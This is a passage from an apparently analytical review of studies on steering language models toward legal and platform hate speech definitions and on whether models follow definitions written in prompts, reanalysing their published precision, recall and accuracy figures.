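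Researchers also need to know whether a difference between two scores could be due to the choice of posts. A common method is the bootstrap, in which they draw a new set of posts at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average score. They repeat this at least a thousand times, and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval. Meister and colleagues found intervals of 0.226 ± 0.006 for Anthropic Opus and 0.229 ± 0.006 for GPT-4 when the models stated percentages, so their order in the ranking means little.

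The shared task instead compared systems item by item with a significance test and counted them as tied if the test found no difference. On MultiPICo, which has almost 19,000 texts in all, published scores of 0.422 and 0.439 differed significantly. On the question dataset, which has only 500 pairs, systems scoring 0.983 and 1.200 tied for first place.

Neither method removes the noise floor. Drawing new sets of posts shows how much the average varies from set to set, but if every post has three annotators, the noise in their votes is part of every average.

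The uncertainty in F1 and recall depends more on the number of violations than on the number of posts. If a model finds 11 of the 22 violations in the Canadian posts, its recall is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Adding a thousand harmless posts would narrow the interval for the average distance but not the one for recall.

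## What happened when models were steered towards legal and platform definitions?

In their 2025 experiment, Luo and colleagues steered two language models towards five of the eleven definitions in the 2023 dataset: section 318, the human rights codes of Alberta and the Northwest Territories, and the policies of Reddit and YouTube. They also steered the models on survey questions and misinformation. They wanted a method for cases where an expert can comment on a few dozen posts but not on every post a platform receives.

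### Building the steering vector

The researchers run the model twice on each of about 50 posts, once with the feedback in the prompt and once without it. Each time, they take the model's activations at one layer and rewrite them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate network that turns the activations into a much larger set of features, most of which are zero for any given text, and can turn the features back into activations. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as insults or legal language. The steering vector is the average difference between the two runs:

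vector = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (features with feedback − features without feedback)

N is the number of posts. Suppose an autoencoder had only three features, and we ran two posts with and without the text of section 318 (all numbers are invented):

| | Insults | Legal language | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1, without section 318 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Post 1, with section 318 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Post 2, without section 318 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
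| Post 2, with section 318 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average difference (the vector) | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

To steer the model on a new post, the researchers add the vector to the post's features, turn the result back into activations and let the remaining layers compute the answer.

Averaging keeps the effects that the feedback has on every post and cancels out those it has on only a few. In the example, most of the vector is "legal language", which any statute in the prompt would add. Each definition's vector includes the effect of having some policy in the prompt, so vectors for different definitions could be largely the same. A vector made from an irrelevant text of the same length would show how large this shared part is, but the paper reports no such control.

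The vector is also the same for every new post. Later layers can still react differently to different posts, but the simplest effect a constant vector can have is to make the model more or less likely to answer Yes in general. That would change the overall label rate without teaching the model which groups section 318 protects.

### Combining several sources

The researchers' other method, pluralistic decoding, works on the model's output probabilities, so it needs no access to the activations. The model answers once for each source, and this formula merges the answers:

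combined = softmax of Σ Hₐ × [(1 + α) × log pₐ − α × log p]

Here pₐ is the probability of an answer when the prompt includes source a's feedback, and p is its probability without feedback. The researchers set the constant α to 0.2. Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.

The term in square brackets comes from an earlier method called contrastive decoding, and it exaggerates whatever the feedback changed. If the model gives Yes a probability of 50% without feedback and 80% with YouTube's policy, the term raises the 80% to 84%.

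Hₐ is the entropy of the model's answer under source a, which is high when the probability is spread over several answers and zero when the model is certain. Luo and colleagues use it to give more weight to sources under which more than one answer is plausible. But this means that a strict rule like section 318 counts for less as the model becomes more certain that a post doesn't advocate genocide. Suppose that section 318 lowers Yes from 50% to 5% on the same post. A simple average of the two sources gives Yes 42.5%, while pluralistic decoding gives it 53%, because the entropy is 0.50 for YouTube's policy and only 0.20 for section 318 (with natural logarithms).

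The formula also doesn't preserve proportions. If five sources each raise the model's probability of Yes from 50% without feedback to 70%, a combined answer meant to represent their spread of opinion should also be 70%. The published formula gives 96%, because it adds the weighted scores without dividing by the total weight. In preliminary tests, however, the researchers found that pluralistic decoding didn't change the output significantly.

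### Models, data and labels

Luo and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from 2024. Both were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The researchers chose base models because an earlier study had found that they adapt best to different perspectives. Other teams had already trained sparse autoencoders for both models.

They tested the legal hate speech dataset, the international survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA, and a dataset from *Misinformation with Legal Consequences (MisLC)* (2024). For MisLC, experts judged whether claims contain misinformation under laws on subjects such as elections, privacy and hate speech.

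For hate speech, the prompt includes the policy, the post and, in some cases, an annotator's comment, and asks for Yes, No or Unsure. The researchers took the model's most probable next token as its label and counted anything other than these three options as Unsure. An Unsure in their results can therefore mean that the model chose that option or that its output was unusable. The second case matters because, as they acknowledge, steering with SAE vectors leads to more nonsensical output. They also warn that adding a space after the prompt's final colon can change the results dramatically.

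To make the vectors, they took the 50 training posts with the most written feedback. Only about 39 posts had any, so they picked the other 11 at random. Using up to 150 posts brought no improvement.

The researchers ran each experiment once. Because they read the labels from the model's probabilities, another run would give the same result. But choosing a different 50 posts or different test posts might change it, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The results also vary with the layer. For Llama, layers 30 and 31 worked best for survey questions, but performance on the two legal datasets dropped at those layers. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of posts for choosing the layer. If the researchers chose it on the test posts, the published scores are somewhat too good.

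### Survey answers from different countries

Luo and colleagues measured the distance between label distributions for only one of the three datasets, GlobalOpinionQA. The prompt gives the model a country of origin, and the reference distribution comes from the answers of people in that country.

The feedback came from other language models, not from those people. These models wrote passages from six perspectives per question. Two of the resulting vectors are called "reddit_right" and "asia_culture". The first, for example, steered the model towards right-leaning Reddit users, but the model was compared with the population of a country.

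The table shows the Jensen-Shannon (JS) distance, where lower is better, and the micro-F1 for the most popular answer. When each question has one answer, micro-F1 is normally the percentage of questions on which the model's top answer is right.

| Setting | Llama, JS distance | Llama, micro-F1 | Gemma, JS distance | Gemma, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.345 | 36.9 | 0.414 | 27.9 |
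| Three examples in the prompt | 0.347 | 12.8 | 0.290 | 1.2 |
| Steering vectors | 0.291 | 40.5 | 0.289 | 42.4 |
| Steering vectors and pluralistic decoding | 0.291 | 39.2 | 0.318 | 41.2 |
| Full feedback and pluralistic decoding | 0.245 | 47.9 | 0.239 | 46.2 |

The vectors reduced Llama's distance by 16%, and full feedback, which uses all six passages for every question, reduced it by 29%. Both also improved the top answers. Vectors therefore seem to capture part of what the passages contribute, with much less computation for each new question.

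Distance alone can be a poor guide to how often Gemma's top answer is right. Three examples and steering vectors give almost the same distance (0.290 and 0.289), but the top answer is right about 1% of the time with the examples and 42% with the vectors.

But 1.2% is far worse than picking answers at random, so there must be another cause. Perhaps the model rarely gave a valid answer. To calculate the distance, the researchers looked for the answer options among the model's ten most probable tokens and rescaled the probabilities of those they found. A model that puts most of its probability on other tokens can still get a fairly low distance, because the rescaling ignores those tokens.

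The rescaling may also have flattened every distribution. According to the paper, the evaluation code applies softmax to the probabilities. If it does exactly that, a model that is certain of one answer out of four is recorded as giving that answer a probability of only 48%. People in most countries are divided on these questions, so flat distributions tend to be fairly close to theirs. Without pluralistic decoding, the researchers also averaged the model's outputs for the different perspectives, and an average of several overconfident distributions is flatter than any one of them. Some of the improvement in distance could come from this flattening rather than a better idea of what people in the country think. A comparison with a uniform guess would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

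### Overall scores on hate speech

The main hate speech results combine all five definitions. They include an F1 score for finding violations and a micro-F1 over all labels, but no distance.

| Setting | Llama, F1 for Yes | Llama, micro-F1 | Gemma, F1 for Yes | Gemma, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 15.3 | 45.1 | 36.8 | 81.1 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 33.0 | 90.1 | 46.3 | 88.7 |
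| Steering vectors | 30.4 | 84.6 | 21.4 | 49.9 |
| Steering vectors and pluralistic decoding | 28.9 | 83.4 | 15.2 | 87.9 |
| Full feedback and pluralistic decoding | 23.7 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 94.0 |

The vectors doubled Llama's F1 but lowered Gemma's from 36.8 to 21.4. Putting three labeled examples in the prompt worked better than steering for both models, and with ten examples Llama's F1 rose to 53.8. The abstract's claim that steering offers "consistent improvement over zero-shot and few-shot baselines" doesn't hold for this dataset, and the researchers mention in the main text that Gemma on hate speech is an exception.

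They suspect that the examples helped because the violations share words or phrasing that a model can pick up without understanding the definitions. The way the dataset was built makes this likely. Law students wrote or edited many of the violations. Luo and colleagues report in the 2023 paper that they found the 1,500 easy negatives by searching Reddit for posts that scored as unlike every known violation on a similarity measure. A model can label most of these correctly by noticing that they are about other topics.

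Gemma's 77.7 with full feedback is by far the best score, but it may not measure how well the model applies a definition. The researchers used all the available feedback here, and the prompt has a place for comments on the post itself. The students' comments in the 2023 dataset include "degrades women" and "Wilful promotion of hatred". If the prompt included comments like these, they would have revealed the answer. A moderator's tool wouldn't have such comments for new posts.

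### Did section 318 produce the fewest Yes answers?

The researchers expected the section 318 vector to produce the fewest Yes answers. They present the labels for each vector as a chart without printing the counts. But they do publish precision and recall for each vector on Llama, and we can calculate the number of Yes answers from these:

correct Yes answers = recall × violations in the data

all Yes answers = correct Yes answers ÷ precision

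The published recall figures are consistent with there being 55 violations. Under section 318, the model found 30 of them (54.5%). These 30 made up 22.1% of its Yes answers, so it must have answered Yes about 136 times.

| Definition | Protected groups it lists | Recall | Precision | Correct Yes answers | All Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Territories' code | 13 | 47.3% | 22.2% | 26 | 117 |
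| Alberta's code | 10 | 50.9% | 21.7% | 28 | 129 |
| Section 318 | 7 | 54.5% | 22.1% | 30 | 136 |
| Reddit's policy | 8 | 52.7% | 21.2% | 29 | 137 |
| YouTube's policy | 11 | 76.4% | 12.4% | 42 | 338 |

The last two columns are reconstructed, not published. For YouTube, the rounded precision is consistent with 338 to 340 Yes answers, and only 338 also fits the published F1. If the data contained a different number of violations, all the counts would scale by the same factor, so the ratios between definitions would not change.

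The results don't follow the expected order. The vector for section 318 came third, with 16% more Yes answers than the vector for the Northwest Territories' code, which led to the fewest. Yet that code lists almost twice as many groups as section 318 and forbids speech far milder than advocating genocide. The researchers acknowledge that apart from YouTube's, the vectors are "at a similar level". The paper doesn't report how many posts the model flagged under one vector but not another, so readers can't tell whether the differences among those four are more than chance.

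The vector for YouTube's policy stood out, producing 2.5 times as many Yes answers as the vector for section 318. More Yes answers were expected, since YouTube's policy bans much more speech. But Reddit's policy is also far broader than section 318, and its vector produced almost the same number of Yes answers as section 318's.

A model that followed both platform policies should flag mostly the same posts in this dataset under each. YouTube's policy lists three kinds of groups that Reddit's does not (age, family affiliation and veteran status), but according to the 2023 paper, the most common targets in the dataset are groups that all eleven definitions protect, except political belief, which neither platform lists. Llama, however, flagged about 200 more posts under YouTube's policy than under Reddit's.

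Only 13 of those extra flags were correct. Under YouTube's vector, the model wrongly flagged 296 posts. If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, only about 170 of its posts were neither violations nor easy negatives. In that case, the model must have flagged more than a hundred easy negatives, which the researchers had selected because they didn't resemble hate speech. The vector probably made the model more likely to answer Yes to any post, since a broad reading of YouTube's policy can't explain those flags.

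### Steering did reduce false alarms

Every vector made Llama stricter than it was without steering. Unsteered, it caught 40 of the 55 violations, a recall of 72.7%. Combined with the F1 of 15.3 from the main results, this implies that it answered Yes roughly 470 times, although the unsteered scores in the two tables differ slightly. Answering Yes to every post would give an F1 of about 14, so unsteered Llama did hardly better.

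Steering with the section 318 vector cut wrong Yes answers from about 430 to 106 and correct ones from 40 to 30, so a larger share of the remaining Yes answers were correct. If steering had removed Yes answers at random, only about 12 correct ones would have remained. Luo and colleagues emphasise the drop in false positives, which matters to a platform whose moderators have to check each flagged post.

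A higher threshold for answering Yes would produce the same pattern. If the model already rated the violations as slightly more hateful than the other posts, raising the threshold would remove mostly wrong Yes answers, without requiring any knowledge of section 318. The similar results for four of the five vectors support this explanation, as does the researchers' conclusion that steering doesn't improve the model's understanding of the task.

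The model still answered Yes too often under every vector. For each violation in the data, it gave about 2.5 Yes answers with the section 318 vector and about six with YouTube's. The reference is apparently the same 55 violations for every vector, so the error for section 318 may be larger than it looks. If only 15 of those 55 posts advocated genocide (an invented number), the model would have given about nine Yes answers for each violation of section 318. Its recall of 54.5% would also be hard to interpret, because some of the violations it "missed" would be posts that section 318 allows.

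### What the No answers show

The researchers base their claim of "some alignment" on the No answers, which were most frequent with the section 318 vector. That vector did not necessarily produce the fewest Yes answers, because the model can also answer Unsure, a category that includes invalid output.

A comparison with Alberta's code shows the difference this makes:

| Definition | All Yes answers | Correct Yes answers | Micro-F1 |
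|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta's code | 129 | 28 | 53.6 |
| Section 318 | 136 | 30 | 83.0 |

If micro-F1 is the percentage of posts that the model labeled correctly, the model scored 29 percentage points higher with the section 318 vector. It gave only two more correct Yes answers, so those can't explain the increase. Correct Unsure answers can't explain it either. The published macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for Yes and Unsure, and for section 318 it is exactly half the F1 for Yes, so the F1 for Unsure must be about zero.

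The gain must therefore consist of correct No answers. The model gave seven more Yes answers with the section 318 vector than with Alberta's, so the additional No answers must have replaced Unsure or invalid ones. This implies that with Alberta's vector the model gave an Unsure or invalid answer on roughly a quarter of the posts or more.

So section 318 could have the most No answers because its vector disrupted the model's output the least. The model might also have answered Unsure more often under Alberta's code because that code is vaguer about what it bans. Separate counts for Unsure and invalid answers would distinguish the two explanations. Neither explanation would mean the model had learned how narrow section 318 is, because then it should also have answered Yes less often.

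The published figures behind this argument are inconsistent. With 296 wrong flags and 13 missed violations, the model labeled at most 56% of the 709 test posts correctly under YouTube's vector, but the published micro-F1 is 59.8. Either the test set was larger than the paper states or the score isn't the percentage of correct labels. A larger test set wouldn't affect the comparison between Alberta and section 318, but a different definition of the score could change it. The number of Yes answers doesn't depend on micro-F1.

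To show that steering reproduces a definition's label distribution, the researchers would have to compare the model's labels under that definition with human labels for the same definition. They don't report the distance between the two for any of the five definitions. The dataset could hardly support this comparison for most definitions, because the labels for nine of the eleven differ only by protected group. But the law students judged section 318 separately, so the comparison is possible for the definition that matters most to the claim. It would also need a second model, because the published precision and recall for each definition are for Llama only, and steering made the hate speech scores worse on Gemma.

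### Vectors for individual annotators

On the misinformation dataset, the researchers made a vector for each of three annotators from that annotator's comments on individual claims, which is closer to steering a model towards one person's judgement. The model gave similar labels with the first two vectors. With the third, it answered Yes more often, so it found more misinformation but also raised more false alarms.

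Perhaps the third annotator is stricter than the others. The paper doesn't report how often each annotator answered Yes, so we can't check. The results for the two models give some reason for doubt:

| Vector | Llama, F1 for Yes | Llama, micro-F1 | Gemma, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 14.7 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| Annotator 2 | 18.5 | 74.1 | 50.9 |
| Annotator 3 | 17.2 | 59.8 | 73.3 |

The third annotator's vector stands out on Llama, but on Gemma the second's does. If the vectors captured a stable trait of each annotator, we would expect the same annotator to stand out in both models. Micro-F1 is only indirect evidence, since either extra Yes answers or extra Unsure answers can lower it.

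The comments may also be poorly suited to this purpose. In this dataset, they include sources for checking whether a claim is true, and a source about one election doesn't help with a claim about vaccines. Averaging over 50 claims removes most of what is particular to each and leaves what an annotator's comments have in common, which could be a strict standard or just a habit of writing long notes.

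Steering also affected the Unsure label here. The three vectors together raised Llama's micro-F1 on misinformation from 30.6 to 71.8 and barely changed its F1 for Yes (16.1 to 16.9), but its macro-F1 fell from 20.6 to 11.0. Macro-F1 averages the scores for Yes and Unsure, so the F1 for Unsure must have dropped from about 25 to 5. The steered model was right more often because it answered No more often, but it became much worse at identifying claims that the experts found unclear. A platform that sends unclear cases to a human would be worse off, even though the share of correct labels more than doubled.

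### General rules and specific comments

On the hate speech dataset, Luo and colleagues also compared vectors made from coarse feedback with those made from granular feedback. F1 scores varied from layer to layer, and neither kind of vector was consistently better.

If definitions and comments work equally well, a developer can skip the expensive comments. But we would also expect similar F1 scores if the vectors contained little of either. A definition of genocide and a remark about one insult are very different texts, so vectors that preserved their content should lead to different labels. The F1 scores could still be similar, since two models can make the same number of errors on different posts. Comparing the labels post by post would show whether the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable or just equally weak.

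### Later versions and replications

The paper appeared in November 2025 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. There seems to be no independent replication and no later version that gives distances for each definition. Newer work on activation steering for different values includes *VISPA* (2026) and *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026). The second proposes a measure that would be useful here, which subtracts a vector's effect on other targets from its effect on the intended target. A vector that moves everything equally scores zero.

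When applied to hate speech, the section 318 vector is meant to remove Yes answers on posts that break platform rules but don't advocate genocide. Removing Yes answers on harmless posts is also an improvement, but any of the other vectors should do that. The researchers have released their code, so others could count both effects without collecting new labels for section 318.

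## Does a definition written in the prompt change the labels as it should?

A steering vector compresses a definition into one direction that is the same for every post. With the definition in the prompt, the model can apply each clause to each post, so we might expect its labels to follow the definition more closely. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested this by giving nine language models definitions of toxic or hateful speech, some of which fit the dataset and some of which didn't.

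The researchers' summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". It may be toxic in an online game, because it insults another player, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. The same model should therefore answer Yes under a gaming definition and No under a hate speech definition.

### Datasets and definitions

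The five main datasets differ in what they count as a positive label and in how common it is:

- Twitter Hate: hate speech in tweets (5.8% of the dataset)
- Jigsaw: toxic forum comments (9.6%)
- Fox News: hateful comments on news articles (28.5%)
- OLID: offensive tweets (33.2%)
- GameTox: toxic chat messages in games (42.5%)

A sixth dataset, Jigsaw Unintended Bias, served as a check because its creators had tried to reduce the labels' bias against identity groups. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and range from Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). Each model labeled 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each dataset.

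The baseline prompt, called zero-shot, only named the concept, such as "toxic". Other prompts added the dataset's own definition, four labeled examples, or both. The mismatched prompts replaced the dataset's definition with one from another dataset. Of the six definitions, two are narrow and cover only attacks on people's identity, while two are broad and include, for example, sarcasm and disrespect.

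### Four ways to measure the effect

Suppose people call 30 of 100 chat messages toxic, and we run a model with and without a definition (invented numbers):

| | Without definition | With definition |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 25 | 23 |
| Harmless but flagged | 15 | 7 |
| Toxic but missed | 5 | 7 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 55 | 63 |

Prediction bias is the share of items the model labels positive minus the share that are actually positive. It is +10 percentage points (40% − 30%) without the definition and 0 with it.

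The other measures compare the two runs message by message. Suppose the definition corrects 10 of the 20 original errors and makes 4 of the 80 correct labels wrong. The change rate is then 14%, the rescue rate 50% (10 ÷ 20) and the corruption rate 5% (4 ÷ 80). The model still labels 14 messages wrongly, even though its bias is zero.

### Narrow definitions lower the rate and broad ones raise it

The table shows averages for all nine models, in percent, with bias in percentage points.

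| Definition in the prompt | Scope | Change rate | Bias | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | varies | 11.3 | reference | 82.0 | 88.1 |
| Twitter hate speech | narrow | 23.1 | −12.1 | 78.5 | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech | narrow | 17.5 | −7.2 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| GameTox toxicity | medium | 15.4 | +0.5 | 79.6 | 86.5 |
| OLID offensive language | medium | 10.9 | +5.1 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
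| General toxicity | broad | 9.2 | +8.8 | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| Gaming toxicity | broad | 13.3 | +13.1 | 76.4 | 88.5 |

The models clearly respond to the definitions, but their positive rates don't neatly follow the order that the terms "narrow" and "broad" suggest, because the definitions also differ in other ways. The gaming definition produced a higher positive rate than OLID's, even though OLID's covers any profanity and the gaming definition explicitly allows "damn!" when it isn't aimed at a player.

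The paper gives no number for the dataset's own definition, only "ref", so the other figures may be differences from the rate under that definition, not from the true rate. Either way, the table doesn't show what share of texts the models flagged when given the dataset's definition.

The rows also cover different datasets. The Fox News definition can't be a mismatch on the Fox News dataset, so its row averages only the other four. This undermines the paper's claim that the mismatched Fox News definition "actually outperforms" the right one, 82.6% to 82.0%. Fox News is one of the harder datasets. For the six models with published results by dataset, accuracy with no definition in the prompt is 79.6% on all five datasets and 81.5% when Fox News is left out. Leaving out Fox News is therefore enough to explain the 0.6-point lead.

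When we compare the same six models on the same datasets, only the gaming definition clearly does worse than no definition (76.6% against 79.6%). The GameTox definition does about three points better than none, although it belongs to another dataset.

The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 87.0% without a definition and stayed between 85.0% and 90.6% with any of the definitions. Casanova and colleagues call this a critical calibration failure. But high confidence that "you are awful at this" isn't hate speech can be justified under the definition in the prompt, even if the developer pasted in the wrong one. Still, a developer can't use stated confidence to detect that mistake.

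### Why do two thirds of the errors remain?

Adding instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made without a definition, but this figure includes prompts with the wrong definition. The published error counts are all multiples of eight, which suggests that the researchers tried eight prompts per error: the right definition, the examples, both together, and five mismatched definitions.

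We can calculate the rescue rate for the right definition alone. With only two labels, every change either corrects a wrong label or makes a correct one wrong. The right definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy by 1.7 points, so it must have corrected 6.5% of all labels and made 4.8% wrong. Since 19.7% were wrong to begin with, its rescue rate was about 33%. The mismatched definitions therefore don't explain why the overall rescue rate is so low.

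By the same calculation, the Twitter hate speech definition corrected roughly half the errors on the datasets it did not match. It also made about 14% of the correct labels wrong, compared with 6% for the right definition. A narrow definition mainly changes Yes to No, which corrects false positives even if the definition is wrong for the task.

Errors were harder to correct when the model was confident. Prompts corrected 51.8% of errors with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but only 20.8% of those above 90%. In a separate test, six of the models received examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of errors overall and 8.5% of the most confident ones. The models could see their earlier answers, which may have encouraged them to repeat them.

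The paper doesn't report each model's positive rate, but the other measures show how much the models differ (all in percent):

| Model | Accuracy, no definition | Accuracy, right definition | Rescue rate, all prompts | Corruption rate, Twitter definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 80.1 | 37.5 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.8 | 82.1 | 31.3 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 82.3 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
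| Mistral-7B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 31.6 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.0 | 81.0 | 44.2 | 21.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 81.0 | 82.7 | 34.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 38.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.6 | 83.3 | 35.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.3 | 82.2 | 27.8 | 12.6 |

Mistral-Small-24B improves the most when given the right definition and also worsens the most when given a wrong one. Larger models aren't consistently easier to steer. Qwen, the most accurate model without a definition, is the only one that the right definition made worse.

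### Does the model's own concept predict its accuracy?

Casanova and colleagues suspected that a model labels more accurately if its understanding of a concept is already close to the dataset's definition. They asked each model to describe the concept in its own words, then compared this description with the dataset's definition using six sentence encoders, which turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The average similarity across the encoders is the model's definition-specific familiarity (DSF).

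Across the 54 pairs of nine models and six datasets, the raw correlation between DSF and accuracy without a definition was +0.74, but much of this reflects differences between datasets. Jigsaw, for example, is a hard dataset, and its one-sentence definition resembles the models' descriptions least. After the researchers removed such differences, the partial correlation was +0.41 (95% confidence interval +0.15 to +0.62). Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no positive correlation.

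A partial correlation of 0.41 means that DSF accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41²). Each model appears six times, so the 54 pairs provide weaker evidence than 54 independent pairs would. The confidence interval is about as wide as it would be if the pairs were independent, so it is probably too narrow. A generally better model might also both describe concepts more clearly and label texts more accurately, and controlling for the dataset doesn't rule this out. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

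DSF needs no labeled data, so it could still help a developer choose which models to test first, but it can't show whether a model will flag too many posts. Two definitions can have very similar wording and differ only in whether they include insults that don't target a group.

A model can also label texts well while misunderstanding part of the concept. The bachelor's thesis *Which definition of hate speech* (Xiong, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 usually recognised hateful content and its target without a definition. But when asked about dominance, one of the criteria that Khurana and colleagues proposed, the models treated almost all hostile speech as dominating.

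### Swapping the definitions of the labels

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a more extreme conflict. One of its four datasets was HateXplain, whose three labels (hate speech, offensive, normal) can be paired with three definitions in six ways, only one of which is correct. In a wrong pairing, the prompt might define "normal" as language that expresses hatred towards a group.

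The researchers compared the models' labels with the original ones using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On HateXplain, the results were:

| Model | Correct assignment | Average of wrong assignments | No definitions | Expert definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
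| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

GPT-4 seems to rely mostly on the usual meaning of the label names when their definitions are swapped, although Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from the swaps that models "generally prioritize the explicit definitions". A model that ignored the definitions would keep its score of 0.42 after a swap. One that followed them completely would score slightly below zero on average (about −0.08 if its errors were spread evenly), because it would call hateful posts "normal". GPT-4 scored 0.27, less than a third of the way from the first score to the second. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74.

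Mistral-7B's unchanged score of 0.05 doesn't show that it ignores definitions, because it hardly classified the posts better than chance in the first place.

The researchers also tested incorrect definitions. On HateXplain, GPT-4 scored 0.31 with incorrect definitions, 0.36 with slightly incorrect ones and 0.44 with correct ones. It therefore did almost as well with an incorrect definition as with none (0.33). But the correct definitions (0.44), the correct assignment (0.42) and the expert definitions (0.36) seem to be the same condition, reported in three tables. If so, GPT-4's score varies by 0.08 without any change in the definition, and its gain from 0.33 to 0.36 with expert definitions is too small to show that they helped.

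Other parts of a prompt can also interfere with the definition. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) kept the correct definitions but swapped two labels in the examples. Of the test texts that Llama-3.3-70B had given either label before the swap, it switched to the other label on 9% in one dataset and 79% in another. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) reports that models' labels also depend on the order of the categories in the prompt, which shouldn't matter if the models apply the definitions.

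### Adding one element at a time

Developers usually want to know which wording in a definition works, rather than what happens when they replace the whole definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) identifies 14 elements in 20 existing definitions. Four form a basic definition: the form of communication, the target, the harmful content, and the group characteristic that motivates the attack. The others add detail, such as a list of characteristics, possible consequences, exceptions, or a statement that hate speech can be implicit.

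The researchers combined these elements into definitions and tested three small models on three datasets. Each dataset had 3,901 texts, of which 68% were hateful. The table shows the change in macro-F1 score, in points, when the prompt included the dataset's own definition instead of no definition.

| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −8.1 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
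| Mistral-7B | −3.5 | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | +3.8 | +1.4 | +0.6 |

The right definition lowered the score in five of nine cases. Some of the small differences may be noise, since the models sampled their answers. Flan-T5 gave the same label in all three runs on only about 58% to 78% of texts.

HateCheck shows which posts account for the changes, because it consists of short test cases sorted by type. One group looks hateful but isn't, such as "Saying that you hate women shows how misguided you are". Another contains hate in a less direct form, such as "Never trust a single word said by a woman". The error rates were:

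| Definition | Llama, misleading harmless posts | Llama, indirect hate | Mistral, misleading harmless posts | Mistral, indirect hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 1.7% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| With a statement on implicit hate | 67.2% | 0.4% | 28.4% | 15.7% |
| With exceptions | 53.9% | 1.6% | 23.3% | 27.1% |

The statement on implicit hate made Llama catch slightly more indirect hate but raise many more false alarms. The exceptions had the reverse effect on Mistral. In both cases, the model may simply have become more or less willing to answer Yes. But the statement on implicit hate led Mistral to make fewer errors of both kinds. A change in willingness alone couldn't do that, so the definition must have helped it distinguish hateful posts from the others.

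### Why the studies disagree

In one study, expert definitions raised Llama-3-8B's MCC on HateXplain from 0.14 to 0.23, but in another, the right definition lowered the same version's macro-F1 on HateCheck by eight points.

The label names convey more about the task in HateCheck than in HateXplain. HateXplain separates hate speech from offensive language, and a model needs a definition to determine where the dataset's boundary lies. HateCheck only requires deciding whether a text is hate speech. Melis and colleagues also suspect that Llama's training data included HateCheck, which would have raised the model's score without a definition and left less room for improvement.

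Whether a definition seems to help also depends on the share of hateful texts in the dataset. If a definition makes a model answer Yes more often, most of the extra Yes answers may be correct in a dataset where 68% of texts are hateful but wrong in one where 6% are. The choice of measure can also change whether the definition seems to help, because accuracy, MCC and macro-F1 penalise these errors differently.

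Casanova and colleagues swapped related definitions, such as hate speech for toxicity, which is why they found a consistent response to the definition's scope. A model can follow such a swap by becoming stricter or more lenient. To follow a prompt that defines "normal" as hateful, a model would have to stop using the word's ordinary meaning, and GPT-4 mostly didn't.

### The right direction, the right level and the right posts

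Casanova and colleagues had no human labels made under the mismatched definitions, so they couldn't check whether these definitions changed the positive rate enough. For example, they gave models the Twitter hate speech definition for game chat but compared the results with labels based on GameTox's own definition. A model that followed the hate speech definition perfectly would lose accuracy in this test because it would stop flagging ordinary insults.

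The published accuracies still imply a minimum for the share of messages the models flagged. With the Twitter definition, the six models agreed with the human labels on 85.0% of GameTox messages. People had called about 42.5% toxic, so even if every disagreement was a toxic message the models missed, they flagged 27.5%. Under this definition, insults that don't target identity groups are not hate speech. Unless more than a quarter of these chat messages attack an identity group, the models flagged too many.

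The gap is clearer on Jigsaw, where people called only 9.6% of comments toxic and the models were 73.0% accurate with the Twitter definition. Even if the models missed every toxic comment, they must also have wrongly flagged 17.4% of comments to make that many errors. So with a definition of hate speech in the prompt, the models flagged nearly twice as many comments as people had found toxic in any way. Both calculations assume that the random samples had about the same share of toxic texts as the full datasets.

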